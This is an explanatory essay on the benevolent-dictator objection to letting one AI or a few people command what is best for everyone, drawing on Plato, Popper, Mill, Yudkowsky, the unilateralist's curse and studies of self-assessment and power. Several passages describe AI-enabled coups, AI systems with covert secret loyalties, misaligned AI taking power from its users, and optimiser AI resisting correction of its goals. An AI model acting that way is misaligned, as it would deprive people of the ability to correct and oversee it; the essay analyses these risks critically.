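# The benevolent-dictator objection to letting an AI or a small group decide what is best for everyone

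## What does the benevolent-dictator objection say?

The benevolent-dictator objection is an argument against letting one AI system, or a few people who command one, decide what is best for everyone. A benevolent dictator here is a ruler, human or AI, who means well by the people they rule but whom those people can neither check nor remove. Its proponents grant that the ruler means well but deny that this is reason enough to hand over the power.

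Most proposals of this kind involve superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose the head of an AI company has one that faithfully carries out his instructions. He offers to end war and disease if the world's governments give him the final say over what the system does. A rival with a similar system makes the same offer. Both are sincere and able to deliver, and neither plans to hold a vote afterwards. He would let people redesign their bodies and minds as they please because he thinks it cruel to forbid this, but his rival would forbid it because she thinks it would destroy most of what makes a human life worth living. Each regards the world the other would create as a catastrophe.

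The offer to cure disease and end war is a serious one, and anyone with a sick child has a strong reason to accept it. A cure needs no ruler because a laboratory can publish it, so the objection concerns ending war. That probably does require somebody who can overrule armies, and who could then overrule everyone else on everything else.

### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. Nearly everyone who seeks such power believes that their own values are good.
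2. This self-assessment, an agent's own judgement of how good its values and motives are, is unreliable.
3. Rulers who are all sincere can still want incompatible worlds.
4. If nobody can remove a ruler, nobody can make the ruler correct an error.

The conclusion is that good intentions are not sufficient grounds for handing over the power.

Premises 1 and 2 are connected, because if good and bad candidates both believe they are good, learning that a candidate believes this does little to help the public tell which kind it is. Premise 3 raises a problem that better self-knowledge would not solve. Even if both company heads passed a perfect test of sincerity, the public would still have to choose between a world with redesigned minds and a world without them.

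Premise 4 concerns the consequences of choosing wrongly. Voters can reasonably take a chance on a doubtful candidate when there is another election in four years, but not under lock-in, where one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced. Past dictators eventually died, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, argues that the leaders of such a coup might stay in power indefinitely, because they could set AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future.

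Someone who thinks that all wise people end up with the same values will reject premise 3, but the other three premises still make a case. Rejecting premise 4 weakens the objection more. If the public could take the power back, a few years under a well-meaning ruler would be an experiment, perhaps a foolish one, and the unreliability of self-assessment would matter about as much as it does in hiring a chief executive. Much of the objection's force therefore depends on how permanent the arrangement is. A ruler whom nobody can remove might notice and correct his own mistakes, and some defenders of concentrated power expect that a ruler with nothing left to fear would grow kinder over time. Both possibilities are consistent with premise 4, which is only that correction would then depend on the ruler.

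The objection's conclusion is that anyone who asks for the power to decide for everyone must offer more than sincerity, such as a test of their values that outsiders can run or a way for the public to take the power back. It does not follow that a well-meaning ruler would rule badly, or that the alternatives are better.

### Selfishness, malfunction and illegitimacy

Three other worries about powerful AI lie close to this one, and people often run them together.

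The benevolent-dictator objection concerns candidates a reasonable person might vote for. It does not address the openly selfish tyrant, because nobody proposes to give such a person the final say. Precautions against the two kinds of candidate still overlap, since a selfish person can pretend to be sincere.

Another concern is misalignment, where an AI does not do what its makers intended. Much AI safety research tries to prevent this, but the benevolent-dictator objection applies even if that research succeeds. Forethought makes the same point about coups. It argues that if people learn how to align AI systems to a chosen goal, they can align them to one person as easily as to the good of society. If the alignment fails without anyone noticing, the coup may succeed for a while, until the AI systems take power from the people who staged it. Solving alignment would prevent the AI systems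 from taking over, but a person could still use them to stage a coup. That person's values would also matter more, because the systems would reliably act on them.

The third worry is that rule over people who cannot refuse it is wrong however well it goes. In *From the archives*, an article on democracy for *The Economist*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) wrote that a dictator, "even if he were benevolent, would rob all others of their responsibility". Someone who holds this view does not need the premises about self-assessment and disagreement, and would reject even a ruler whose values were provably perfect. The benevolent-dictator objection rests instead on the chance of error, so it should persuade even someone who cares only about how well the world goes.

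### The two arrangements under attack

The company head in the example commands an obedient AI, built to carry out the intentions of particular people. The alternative is a value-aligned AI, built to act on good values of its own, whoever gives the instructions. If the company head ordered a massacre, an obedient AI would carry it out and a value-aligned AI would refuse. The value-aligned AI would also refuse if a majority of the public voted for the massacre, which is why some people find the idea attractive and others alarming. Either kind of AI could lead to a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order that no rival can overrule. Forethought sketches how this might happen with obedient AI. Rapid progress gives one country extreme dominance over the others, and whoever seizes that country then effectively controls the rest of the world.

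Where a few people command an obedient AI, all four premises apply to those people, and the evidence for or against the premises is about human beings. The AI removes what has usually held such people back. Dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or go on strike. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them, and eventually, as Forethought notes, even the allies who helped the new ruler to power. This bears most on premise 4, because a ruler who doesn't need anyone's help has no practical reason to listen to anyone.

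The premises apply somewhat differently when a value-aligned AI rules by its own judgement. The AI need not have sought power, but its developers chose its values and presumably believe they chose well, so premise 1 applies to them. The unreliability of self-assessment then matters twice, because the developers have to judge both whether the values they picked are good and whether the AI actually has them. For the second judgement, they may have to rely on what the AI reports about itself. The problem of incompatible worlds arises again as soon as two developers each build such a system. Some designs try to avoid the choice of values altogether, such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more and had thought longer.

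Errors could be harder to correct under an AI than under a human ruler. The usual argument for this is about optimisers, systems that pick whichever actions score highest by some measure of what is good. If the measure is slightly wrong and people want to change it, the system has a reason to stop them, because after the change it would pursue something else and the world would score lower by the old measure. A stubborn human ruler may reason in the same way, but humans also tire, doubt themselves and change their minds. An AI need not be a strict optimiser, and the less it is like one, the weaker the argument. A system with good values might also treat people's ability to correct it as worth protecting, but the public would have to take that on trust too.

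In practice, the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart. Forethought describes a hypothetical military that buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Such robots would usually act lawfully, but some would obey an illegal order. The same report warns of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve society while covertly advancing the interests of a small group, and where each generation of systems can build the loyalty into the next. A public offered rule by a value-aligned AI may therefore, without knowing it, be offered rule by whoever built it.

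### Plato's answer and Popper's question

Plato made the case for giving power to whoever knows best in *The Republic*, where Socrates declares that cities will have no rest from their evils "until philosophers are kings", or kings become philosophers. His argument rests on a distinction between knowledge and opinion. Most people see many beautiful things and many just acts, and form opinions about them. The philosopher grasps beauty itself and justice itself, which do not change, and so has knowledge. A guardian of the laws should not be blind, and people who do not know what justice is are blind in this respect. So if the philosophers match the others in experience and virtue, they should rule. *The Republic* offers this one formal argument and then turns to images. *Philosophy, Forms, and the Art of Ruling* describes the argument as both famous and controversial.

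Plato would therefore deny premise 2 for one class of ruler. He holds that the philosopher's confidence in his own values is reliable because it comes from having seen the truth. But in Plato's own account, Socrates and his companions agree that most people will never believe in absolute beauty and cannot be philosophers. So even if such rulers exist, the people they rule cannot check whether they have the knowledge that is supposed to qualify them. If a superintelligence claimed to have worked out what is good, no one could check the claim, not even the philosophers.

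Plato was also wary of candidates for power. He argues that the most gifted people become the worst of all if they are badly educated. Flatterers gather around a talented young man, hoping to share his future power, and he becomes too proud to listen to anyone who tells him he is a fool. Book VII of *The Republic* adds that the best-governed state is the one whose rulers are most reluctant to govern, and the worst is the one whose rulers are most eager. Both company heads have already failed that test, since they volunteered. The test is shrewd, but it would not help for long, because an ambitious person who knows of it can pretend to be reluctant.

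Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) proposes replacing Plato's question, "Who should rule?", with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. People can hardly avoid answering Plato's question with "the best" or "the wisest", which is useless because nobody recommends rule by the worst. The advice to give a ruling AI "good values" is open to the same complaint. Popper distinguishes governments that the ruled can dismiss without bloodshed from those they can remove only by a successful revolution, and he calls the second type tyranny, "however wise or benevolent". On this definition, a benevolent dictator is a tyrant whatever his values are. Popper also finds a paradox in Plato's question, because the wisest man, once in charge, might in his wisdom decide that the best man should rule, and the best man might decide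 that the majority should.

Popper's reading of Plato as a totalitarian caused an uproar. *Popper's Plato*, an assessment written fifty years later, reports that scholars have come to regard the reading as a major contribution with substantial flaws. Popper's argument for changing the question does not depend on whether he was fair to Plato.

One passage in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* comes close to stating a premise of the objection. Popper argues that a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out whether his measures do what he intended, because authoritarian rule discourages criticism and complaints do not reach him. The problem is worse for a ruler who is rebuilding the whole of society, since this will inconvenience many people for a long time. He has to ignore their unreasonable objections, and in doing so he will stifle reasonable ones too. The argument is somewhat weaker against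 a superintelligence, which could track hospital records and food prices without waiting for anyone to complain. But such tracking helps less when the ruler is mistaken about ends. If he wrongly believes that only contentment matters, he will think things are going well as long as measured contentment is high.

In the other passage, Popper argues that rival benefactors will resort to force. He holds that no rational method can settle what the ideal society is, and that even Plato's most ardent followers would admit this. Two planners who disagree about the ideal society therefore have no shared way to decide who is right, and he concludes that they will fight. That last step is hasty, because people with different ultimate aims do strike bargains. But each of Popper's planners wants to remake all of society, and a society can follow only one such blueprint at a time.

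Popper was confident that institutions could hold rulers in check, and he found some support for this in rulers' dependence on other people, which he took to be permanent or nearly so. He wrote that no ruler has ever been wholly unchecked, because even the strongest tyrant depends on his secret police and his hangmen and has to make concessions to them. He did not rest his case on this, and he said it holds only so long as one man cannot gather enough physical power to dominate all the others. Forethought expects advanced AI to let one person do this. Its recommendations read like answers to Popper's question of how to restrain rulers, applied to a ruler who no longer needs hangmen. For example, it recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

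## Why does a would-be ruler's belief in its own goodness prove so little?

The public learns little from a candidate's sincere belief in his own goodness if bad candidates usually share it. One can calculate how little using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### What sincerity is worth

Suppose that 100 people want the final say over a superintelligence and that 20 of them would rule well. All 20 believe that they would, and so do 72 of the other 80. A candidate picked at random has a 20% chance of being a good ruler. Learning that he believes he would rule well excludes only the eight bad candidates who doubt it. Of the 92 who remain, 20 are right, so the chance rises to 20/92, or about 22%.

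Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the odds that a candidate is good start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. All good candidates believe in their own goodness, and so do 90% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so this belief raises them only slightly.

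These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many bad candidates doubt themselves. If only 40 of the 80 bad candidates believed in themselves, along with all 20 good ones, the chance that a believer is good would rise to 20/60, or about 33%. The chance could also fall if, as Plato thought, the best rulers are reluctant. Suppose good candidates see the difficulties so clearly that only 12 of the 20 feel equal to the job, while 72 of the 80 bad ones do. Then the chance that a confident candidate is good is 12/84, or about 14%, which is lower than the 20% chance for a candidate picked at random.

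A test that bad candidates tend to fail is much stronger evidence than a candidate's belief in its own goodness. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates would rule well, and that 90% of the good candidates and 30% of the bad ones pass the test. Good candidates are then three times as likely to pass as bad ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. The test passes 18 good candidates and 24 bad ones, so someone who passes has about a 43% chance of ruling well.

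A test that could tell good candidates from bad ones would probably be based on how the candidate behaved when he already had some power and stood to lose it, such as whether he left office when his term ended and whether he obeyed court rulings against him that he could have got away with ignoring. A founder who gave his board the right to dismiss him, and left that right in place after the board began to outvote him, has done something that most power-hungry people would find hard. Former subordinates who no longer need the candidate's favour could also give evidence. An eloquent essay on ethics is a poor test, because a bad candidate can write one as easily as a good one.

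Even so, most of the people who pass this test would rule badly. Passing three such tests in a row would raise the chance that a candidate would rule well to 87%, but only if bad candidates who pass one test are no likelier than other bad candidates to pass the next. That is doubtful, because someone who behaves well only while others can punish him may pass all three. With every test, we also have to extrapolate from how someone uses a smaller power to how he would use a much larger one, and holding power may change him.

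Even if the candidate knows his own mind better than the public does, that doesn't entitle him to more confidence than the 72 mistaken candidates. He can remember why he gave money away and what he was thinking when he took an unpopular stand, but they have similar memories and drew the same conclusion from them. He would need evidence about himself that they lack.

### How people rate their own morality

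This illustration depends mostly on the figure of 72 out of 80. Nobody has surveyed aspiring rulers of the world, but psychologists have often asked ordinary people to compare themselves with others. Most people rate themselves more favourably than they rate the average person, a tendency known as the better-than-average effect. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 independent samples with more than 950,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.78 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people place themselves above the average person.

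Zell and colleagues estimated how much journals' preference for striking results could have inflated the figure. Most of their corrections hardly lowered it, and the most severe brought it down to 0.50. The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51). In 11 matched comparisons, it was much weaker among East Asians (0.40) than among participants from Western countries (0.98). But in three of those comparisons, participants separately rated themselves on traits that collectivist cultures prize, and East Asians rated themselves just as favourably on these as Westerners did. People seem to overrate themselves most on whatever their own culture regards as good, though three comparisons are weak evidence for that.

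People can rationally rate themselves above average. They know a good deal about themselves and little about the average stranger, so a cautious guess about the stranger will sit near the middle of the scale even if they have good reason to rate themselves near the top. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to separate this defensible part of the gap between the two ratings from the rest. They analysed answers from 270 participants recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each of 30 traits described them and how well it described the average person. They also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten of the traits concerned morality, such as honesty and manipulativeness, ten competence and drive, and ten sociability.

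The participants rated their own morality very similarly, so each person's self-rating was a good clue to how others would rate themselves. On average, they rated their own honesty at 5.93. By the study's formula, a consistent person with that self-rating should rate the average person's honesty at about 5.65, but the participants rated it at 4.44.

Tappin and McKay found that people's limited knowledge of others justified less than a tenth of the gap between how they rated themselves and how they rated the average person on moral traits. The unjustified part was large (an effect size of 1.11), and 243 of the 270 participants, or 90%, showed it. For sociability, limited knowledge justified the entire gap, so the method does not classify every such gap as irrational.

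The study measured inconsistency, so its results don't show whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Tappin and McKay point out that underrating strangers may be prudent, since trusting a crook can do more harm than distrusting an honest person. Either error is dangerous in a ruler, who will rely too much on his own judgement if he overrates himself and see too little reason to let others overrule him if he underrates them.

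People can also defend their self-ratings by pointing out that moral words are vague. Someone who prizes loyalty and someone who prizes candour may each be better than average by their own definition of goodness. Both self-ratings would then be true, but neither would be much use to a member of the public who defines goodness differently.

Another defence is that most people may really be above average. If a few very dishonest people drag the average down, the majority can truthfully claim to be more honest than average. Sedikides, Meek and colleagues tested this in *Behind bars but above the bar* (2014) on a group whose members were unlikely to be above average. According to Jarrett's *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest* (2014), they surveyed inmates aged 18 to 34 at a prison in south-east England, most of them serving sentences for violence or robbery. The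 inmates rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits, including kindness, honesty and generosity. They also rated themselves above the average member of the community on every trait except obedience to the law, on which they rated themselves about equal.

The sample was small. Jarrett reports 85 inmates, while Zell and colleagues list 79, with an effect of 0.98. A conviction is also an imperfect measure of character, since a man who has committed a robbery may still be unusually generous to his friends. But it is hard to believe that these inmates were, on average, more honest than people outside. This study is the most useful one for the benevolent-dictator objection because it comes closest to measuring how often people who are probably below average think well of themselves.

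The results of a later study are more mixed. In *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (2020), Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues asked 85 male prisoners, most of them serving sentences for sexual offences, and 67 men from the same area to name their worst trait and compare themselves with others on it. The prisoners thought they were about average, even compared with people outside prison, but the men outside said much the same about themselves. More of the prisoners admitted their guilt than denied it, though most denied that they had intended the crime. This is worrying if the public is relying on a ruler's account of his own intentions.

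Telling people about these biases may not help much. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described common biases to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to them. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less biased than others, but the size of the effect varied widely. Zell and colleagues list it as 1.70 among 24 students, 0.57 among 30 students and 0.22 among 76 people outside the university. With so few participants, the margin of error around the last figure just reaches zero. A further experiment bears more directly on a candidate who promises to watch for his own biases. Participants who had rated themselves above average read an explanation of how the better-than-average effect could have influenced them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

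Self-assessment still carries some information. If everybody overrated themselves by the same amount, the people who gave themselves the highest scores would still be the best, and Zell and colleagues stress that people can be biased in this way and still be ranked accurately. A synthesis they cite puts the correlation between self-rated and measured ability at 0.29, so self-ratings account for about 8% of the differences in ability between people. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, found that people who overrate their warmth and concern for others tend to get good ratings for those qualities from people who know them, while people who overrate their competence and drive tend to get worse ones.

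People's behavior gives a weaker signal. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay used economic games to study whether people who feel morally superior behave better. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* summarises the evidence from such games: how superior people felt was unrelated to how far they trusted others with money or how they behaved in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The same summary cites experiments in which people behaved better after being made to feel superior. These mixed results are roughly consistent with the illustration's likelihood ratio of slightly above 1.

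People who think they are good may still not think they are fit to govern the planet. In seven matched samples examined by Zell and colleagues, people rated themselves well above average at easy tasks (1.10) but below average at hard ones (−0.52). If most people regard ruling the world as hard, most would probably turn the job down. The public would then have to choose among the few who accepted, and those few could be more mistaken about themselves than the people in any of these studies.

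### Corrupted hardware

In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary explanation for why someone about to do harm would feel righteous about it. He argues that people may have evolved to do certain things in the sincere belief that they are helping the group, while other evolved tendencies lead them to benefit from the results.

A political revolutionary believes that he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, but once in power he becomes corrupt himself. He never planned to. Ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants, and he has inherited both their righteousness and their tendency to become corrupt later.

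If that is where the feeling comes from, it will arise whether or not the rebel's rule would benefit anyone. The rebel should therefore treat his conviction that he ought to take power as weak evidence that he ought to. He cannot solve the problem by thinking harder, because he would be using the same brain, and a biased judgement feels accurate to the person making it. Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware.

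He concludes that people should follow a rule: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He deliberately did not write "even when it seems to benefit the tribe", because every would-be ruler would then answer that in his case the benefit was real.

This is an odd rule for someone who judges actions by their consequences, as Yudkowsky does. He defends it by considering the consequences of rules instead of single acts. Of the 92 candidates in the earlier numbers who were convinced that they should rule, 20 were right and 72 were wrong. A policy of letting convinced people seize power therefore does more harm than good unless a good ruler does more than 3.6 times as much good as a bad one does harm. Yudkowsky limits the rule to humans because he thinks a well-designed AI would not share the defect, but the evolutionary story alone cannot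 settle whether he is right.

The evolutionary story is the weakest part of the argument. Yudkowsky introduces it as something that may have happened and later treats it as established, without giving evidence. For it to be true, seizing power must have increased the number of a person's descendants, the disposition must have been heritable, and sincere rebels must have done at least as well as cynical ones. All of this is plausible, but rulers could also go bad for more ordinary reasons. For example, power can make a person's existing habits harmful. Someone who finds his cousin a job does little harm as a plumber, but is corrupt if he does the same as a minister.

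The conclusion that a would-be ruler's belief in its own goodness is weak evidence doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation. It requires only that people who are wrong to want power feel justified about as often as people who are right to want it, and the studies of self-ratings make that fairly likely whatever the cause. Without the evolutionary explanation, though, we would lose the reason for thinking that the distortion is especially strong where power is concerned.

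A more awkward objection is that the argument undermines itself. If a person's brain is too corrupt to judge whether he should take power, it seems he shouldn't trust it when it endorses a rule against taking power either. The best answer is that the supposed bias pushes people towards conclusions that benefit them, so a conclusion that denies them power is less suspect, just as a witness is more believable when his testimony damages his own case. Yudkowsky notes that creatures with the opposite bias, who exaggerated the harm their self-interest did to others, would need the opposite rule.

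This answer works for outsiders but not for people who already hold power. A president who tells his rivals that nobody should ever seize power, even for the public good, benefits if they believe him, so his own belief in that rule is as suspect as a rebel's belief in his cause.

It is also unclear what counts as cheating. If a company head offers to end war in return for the final say over a superintelligence, and the world's governments accept, he has arguably not cheated. If he pressures them, he has to use the same unreliable brain to judge whether the pressure was fair. The rule probably helps most where outsiders can easily see a violation, such as a general sending tanks into the capital. It gives much less protection against a ruler who gains power through a series of doubtful contracts.

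### Deciding for other people

A would-be ruler might accept all of this and still object that everyone has to act on beliefs that could be wrong. A surgeon knows she is fallible and operates anyway. If uncertainty about one's own judgement were a reason not to act, nobody could do anything important.

John Stuart Mill discussed this objection in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), his defence of free discussion. He agreed that people must act on their best judgement, and he thought they could feel sure of an opinion without claiming to be infallible. By an assumption of infallibility he meant "the undertaking to decide that question for others", without letting them hear what can be said on the other side. He argued that people are justified in acting on an opinion because others have had every chance to prove it wrong. A surgeon, for example, can operate with a clear conscience because her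 colleagues can criticise her methods and her patient can refuse.

On this view, a modest ruler can assume his own infallibility as much as an arrogant one can. The company head who would let everybody redesign their minds may sincerely say that he could be mistaken. But if he then decides the matter for all of humanity and silences the people who would have shown him his mistake, he is acting as if he could not be wrong, and his modesty makes no difference to them.

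Mill was writing about censorship, so his argument does not quite cover a ruler who lets people say what they like and then ignores them. Someone might still change such a ruler's mind. A surgeon's confidence is reasonable because others can criticise him and his patients can refuse treatment. The ruler's subjects can criticise him, but they have no right to refuse what he decides.

Mill's main example of a good man who made this mistake was Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill described him as the best and most enlightened of his contemporaries, a ruler with almost absolute power over the civilised world who persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would destroy society. Historians dispute how far Marcus was personally responsible for the persecution. Mill concluded that nobody should punish opinions for the public good unless he thinks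 himself wiser and better than Marcus. The example suggests that a ruler can pass nearly every test of character his contemporaries could devise and still be disastrously wrong about something he has decided for everyone, though it does not show that benevolent rulers usually do harm.

### When any one of several can act

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that trouble arises even when agents' judgments are unbiased. In its model, several agents all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action that affects the rest. Each estimates how good the action would be, with random errors that make the estimate too high or too low, and acts if it judges that the action would do more good than harm.

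When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful action will go ahead if even one of them thinks it is beneficial. The agent who acts therefore tends to be the one who most overrates the action, however cautious the others are. This is called the unilateralist's curse. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

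The curse gets worse as the number of agents grows. Suppose that five company heads could each take over the world, that none of them should, and that each has an independent 10% chance of judging that he should. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one makes the attempt. With ten company heads, the chance of at least one attempt is 65%.

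The calculation assumes that their errors are independent, but people who read the same books and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistakes. If they all erred on exactly the same occasions, the chance that at least one would act would stay at 10% however many there were. But a shared tendency to self-flattery would raise the 10% itself. If each of the five had an independent 30% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one would act would be 83%.

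The curse further weakens sincerity as evidence. When one company head out of five comes forward to rule, he is the one who estimated the value of his own rule highly enough to act, and a high estimate is more likely than a typical one to be too high. The four who stayed silent may have had access to the same facts.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity for situations in which any of several well-meaning agents could act alone. Under this principle, each agent should become less willing to do so, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to achieve this. The agents can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. An agent that cannot talk to the others can treat their decision not to act as evidence, since they are presumably as well-meaning as it is. Or it can defer to a vote or an existing institution even though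 it still believes it is right.

Requiring a majority vote among the five company heads would greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken takeover. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring a takeover, the chance that at least one does is 41%, but the chance that three or more do is just under 1%.

If people must defer to the majority, someone who is right but alone has to stand aside. Suppose a takeover really would be for the best, but this is so hard to see that each of five company heads has only an independent 30% chance of recognising it. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one will is 83%. If a majority must agree, the chance of a takeover falls to 16%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg admit that history does not clearly favour their principle of conformity, because dissidents and visionaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress, against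 the wishes of most of their contemporaries.

However, a dissident who publishes a book leaves his opponents free to answer it, and a reformer who fails can try again. An irreversible takeover allows neither, so the case for conformity is much stronger there. Waiting also harms people, such as those who die in wars the ruler would have prevented, and a candidate who is certain of his own judgement will have them in mind. He is therefore the person least likely to accept the principle, which restrains only those who accept it.

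## Do well-meaning rulers with unchecked power rule well?

Even if the company head means everything he says and the world's governments accept his offer, how well he rules will depend on more than his initial values. Power may change him, and frightened subordinates may hide his failures from him. A well-meaning person is also unlikely to win such power, since contests for power tend to reward ruthlessness.

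These three mechanisms (change, information and selection) need different remedies. Careful vetting helps with selection but doesn't stop power from later corrupting a good person. An honest adviser can tell a ruler that his subjects are suffering, but this helps only if the ruler cares.

### Why the worst may get on top

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of how dictatorship selects for unscrupulous people in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He was answering people who thought that totalitarian government had gone wrong only because bad men happened to lead it. Hayek argued that a dictator who wants to impose a single plan on a whole society needs a large body of followers who think alike. Educated people hold varied opinions, so he will find agreement more easily among the docile and the credulous, and he can unite them faster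 against a common enemy than behind a positive programme. He also needs officials to do cruel work, which people with scruples will refuse, so people willing to do anything will rise. Hayek concluded that even a decent dictator would soon have to give up either his plan or his morals.

Hayek's argument assumes that a dictator needs other people. A company head with an obedient AI needs neither a mass following nor torturers, so he might stay decent in a position where Hayek thought decency impossible. But to reach that position, he must build a superintelligence before his rivals do or take control of someone else's. That contest probably favours people who dislike sharing control and are comfortable taking risks on everyone's behalf, though nobody has measured how strongly.

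If powerful people often behave badly, power may have corrupted them, or people who were already corrupt may have been keener to get it. It is hard to tell which from historical evidence, but an experimenter can separate the two explanations by assigning power at random.

### Experiments on power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, studied leaders in games played for real money. Each leader decided how much to pay himself and his followers, who had no say. The experimenters varied the leaders' power by changing how many followers and payment options each leader had.

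The games made selfishness wasteful. For every 5 units a leader gained by choosing a more selfish option, the followers lost 6 between them. Bendahan and colleagues model the leader's choice with a simple formula. Let x be how much the leader takes, n the most that people think a leader may fairly take, L the leader's starting money and g what the leader gains from each unit of x. If c is the discomfort of going one unit past the norm, the leader's satisfaction is

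L + gx − c × max(x − n, 0).

A leader feels no discomfort about taking more up to the norm, n. Beyond n, each further unit brings g in money and c in discomfort, so the leader keeps taking only if g is larger than c. If g is 5 and c is 7, the leader stops at the norm. If power lowers c to 4, the same leader takes as much as the rules allow. The hypothesis was that power lowers c by making leaders pay less attention to norms and to the people their decisions affect.

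The first experiment (478 participants) supported the prediction that power makes leaders more selfish. Leaders with more followers made more selfish choices, and so did leaders with more options. The second experiment (240 participants) followed leaders over repeated decisions and told them what other participants thought a responsible leader should do. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored high on a personality measure of honesty behaved better at first. Bendahan and colleagues had predicted that honesty would also protect leaders from the effect of power, but it did not. If the result holds for larger kinds of power, choosing an honest ruler would mainly improve how the ruler behaves at first.

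In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues reused the design, randomly assigning 177 of 445 business students to be leaders with one or three followers and three or four payment options. Leaders with more options again behaved more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders rely less on principles of justice and the common good in their moral reasoning, but the evidence that this in turn made them more selfish was only suggestive. The follow-up therefore supports the original finding about options better than the one about followers.

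The better-supported half is also the less surprising one. In the students' game, a leader with three options could earn at most €13.50 and had to leave each follower at least €6.50. The fourth option raised the leader's maximum to €18.50 and could leave a follower with 50 cents. Leaders with four options may have behaved worse simply because they had a more profitable way to behave badly, without any change in their characters. This makes little difference to the people they rule, since unchecked power consists largely of having more options.

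Older experiments are weaker evidence. Many asked participants to recall a time when they had power, or to play the role of a manager, and then measured their behavior. Giurge and colleagues point out that people in such studies may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) asked whether power corrupts people or releases the character they already have. According to Bendahan and colleagues, they found that people with a weak moral identity, meaning that being moral matters little to their sense of who they are, were more prone to selfishness when given power. This favours the second view, which would make the choice of ruler matter a great deal. It is in tension with the finding that honest leaders were not protected, although honesty and moral identity are different traits and the two teams used different tasks. Mead et al. (2018) also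 stress that not everyone misuses power. In their follow-up to the testosterone result, they propose that narcissism links power to corruption. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that people with higher testosterone showed more entitlement and more willingness to exploit others.

Giurge and colleagues describe an older money-sharing experiment by Handgraaf and others (2008) in which more power made people more selfish, but the effect shrank when the other player was completely powerless. Some people may feel responsible for a person who is completely helpless. This offers some comfort to people who would live under a superintelligence, but an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot show whether that feeling would survive decades of rule over billions of people.

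### The economic record of autocrats

Defenders of strong rulers often point to Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and China, all of which grew very fast under autocrats. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, accepts that most episodes of very high growth have occurred under autocracy, but warns against reversing the probability. Suppose that 10 countries have had economic miracles, that autocrats ruled 8 of them, and that there have been 100 autocrats in all. Then 80% of miracles happened under autocrats, but an autocrat had only an 8% chance of presiding over one. A public deciding whether to accept a dictator needs the second figure. (These numbers are invented.)

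Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked for that second figure in data on 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted a ruler as an autocrat if the country scored below 6 on a standard democracy scale from −10 to 10. They then estimated how growth in income per person under each autocrat differed from the norm, and counted the differences that were too large to be ordinary fluctuation. If autocrats had no effect on growth, about 2.5% should still have looked unusually good by chance, and another 2.5% unusually bad.

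Of 661 autocrats, about 22 (3.3%) had unusually good growth. Chance alone would produce about 17, and could easily produce 22. But about 45 (6.8%) had unusually bad growth, which is more than chance could easily explain. Rizio and Skali repeated the count of good autocrats under 68 different sets of assumptions, such as ignoring a ruler's first two years or allowing nine years for reforms to work, and never found significantly more than chance predicts. They came closest among the strictest autocracies, where 4.7% of rulers had unusually good growth.

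Rizio and Skali also examined whether growth changed when these rulers took office. Growth did not rise when the successful autocrats took power, so they seem to have inherited economies that were already growing fast. Growth did fall when the unsuccessful ones took power. The first finding is more convincing. Rizio and Skali identified the unsuccessful autocrats by low growth during their terms, so a fall after they took power is partly built into the method. The same method should have produced a rise under the successful autocrats, but none appeared.

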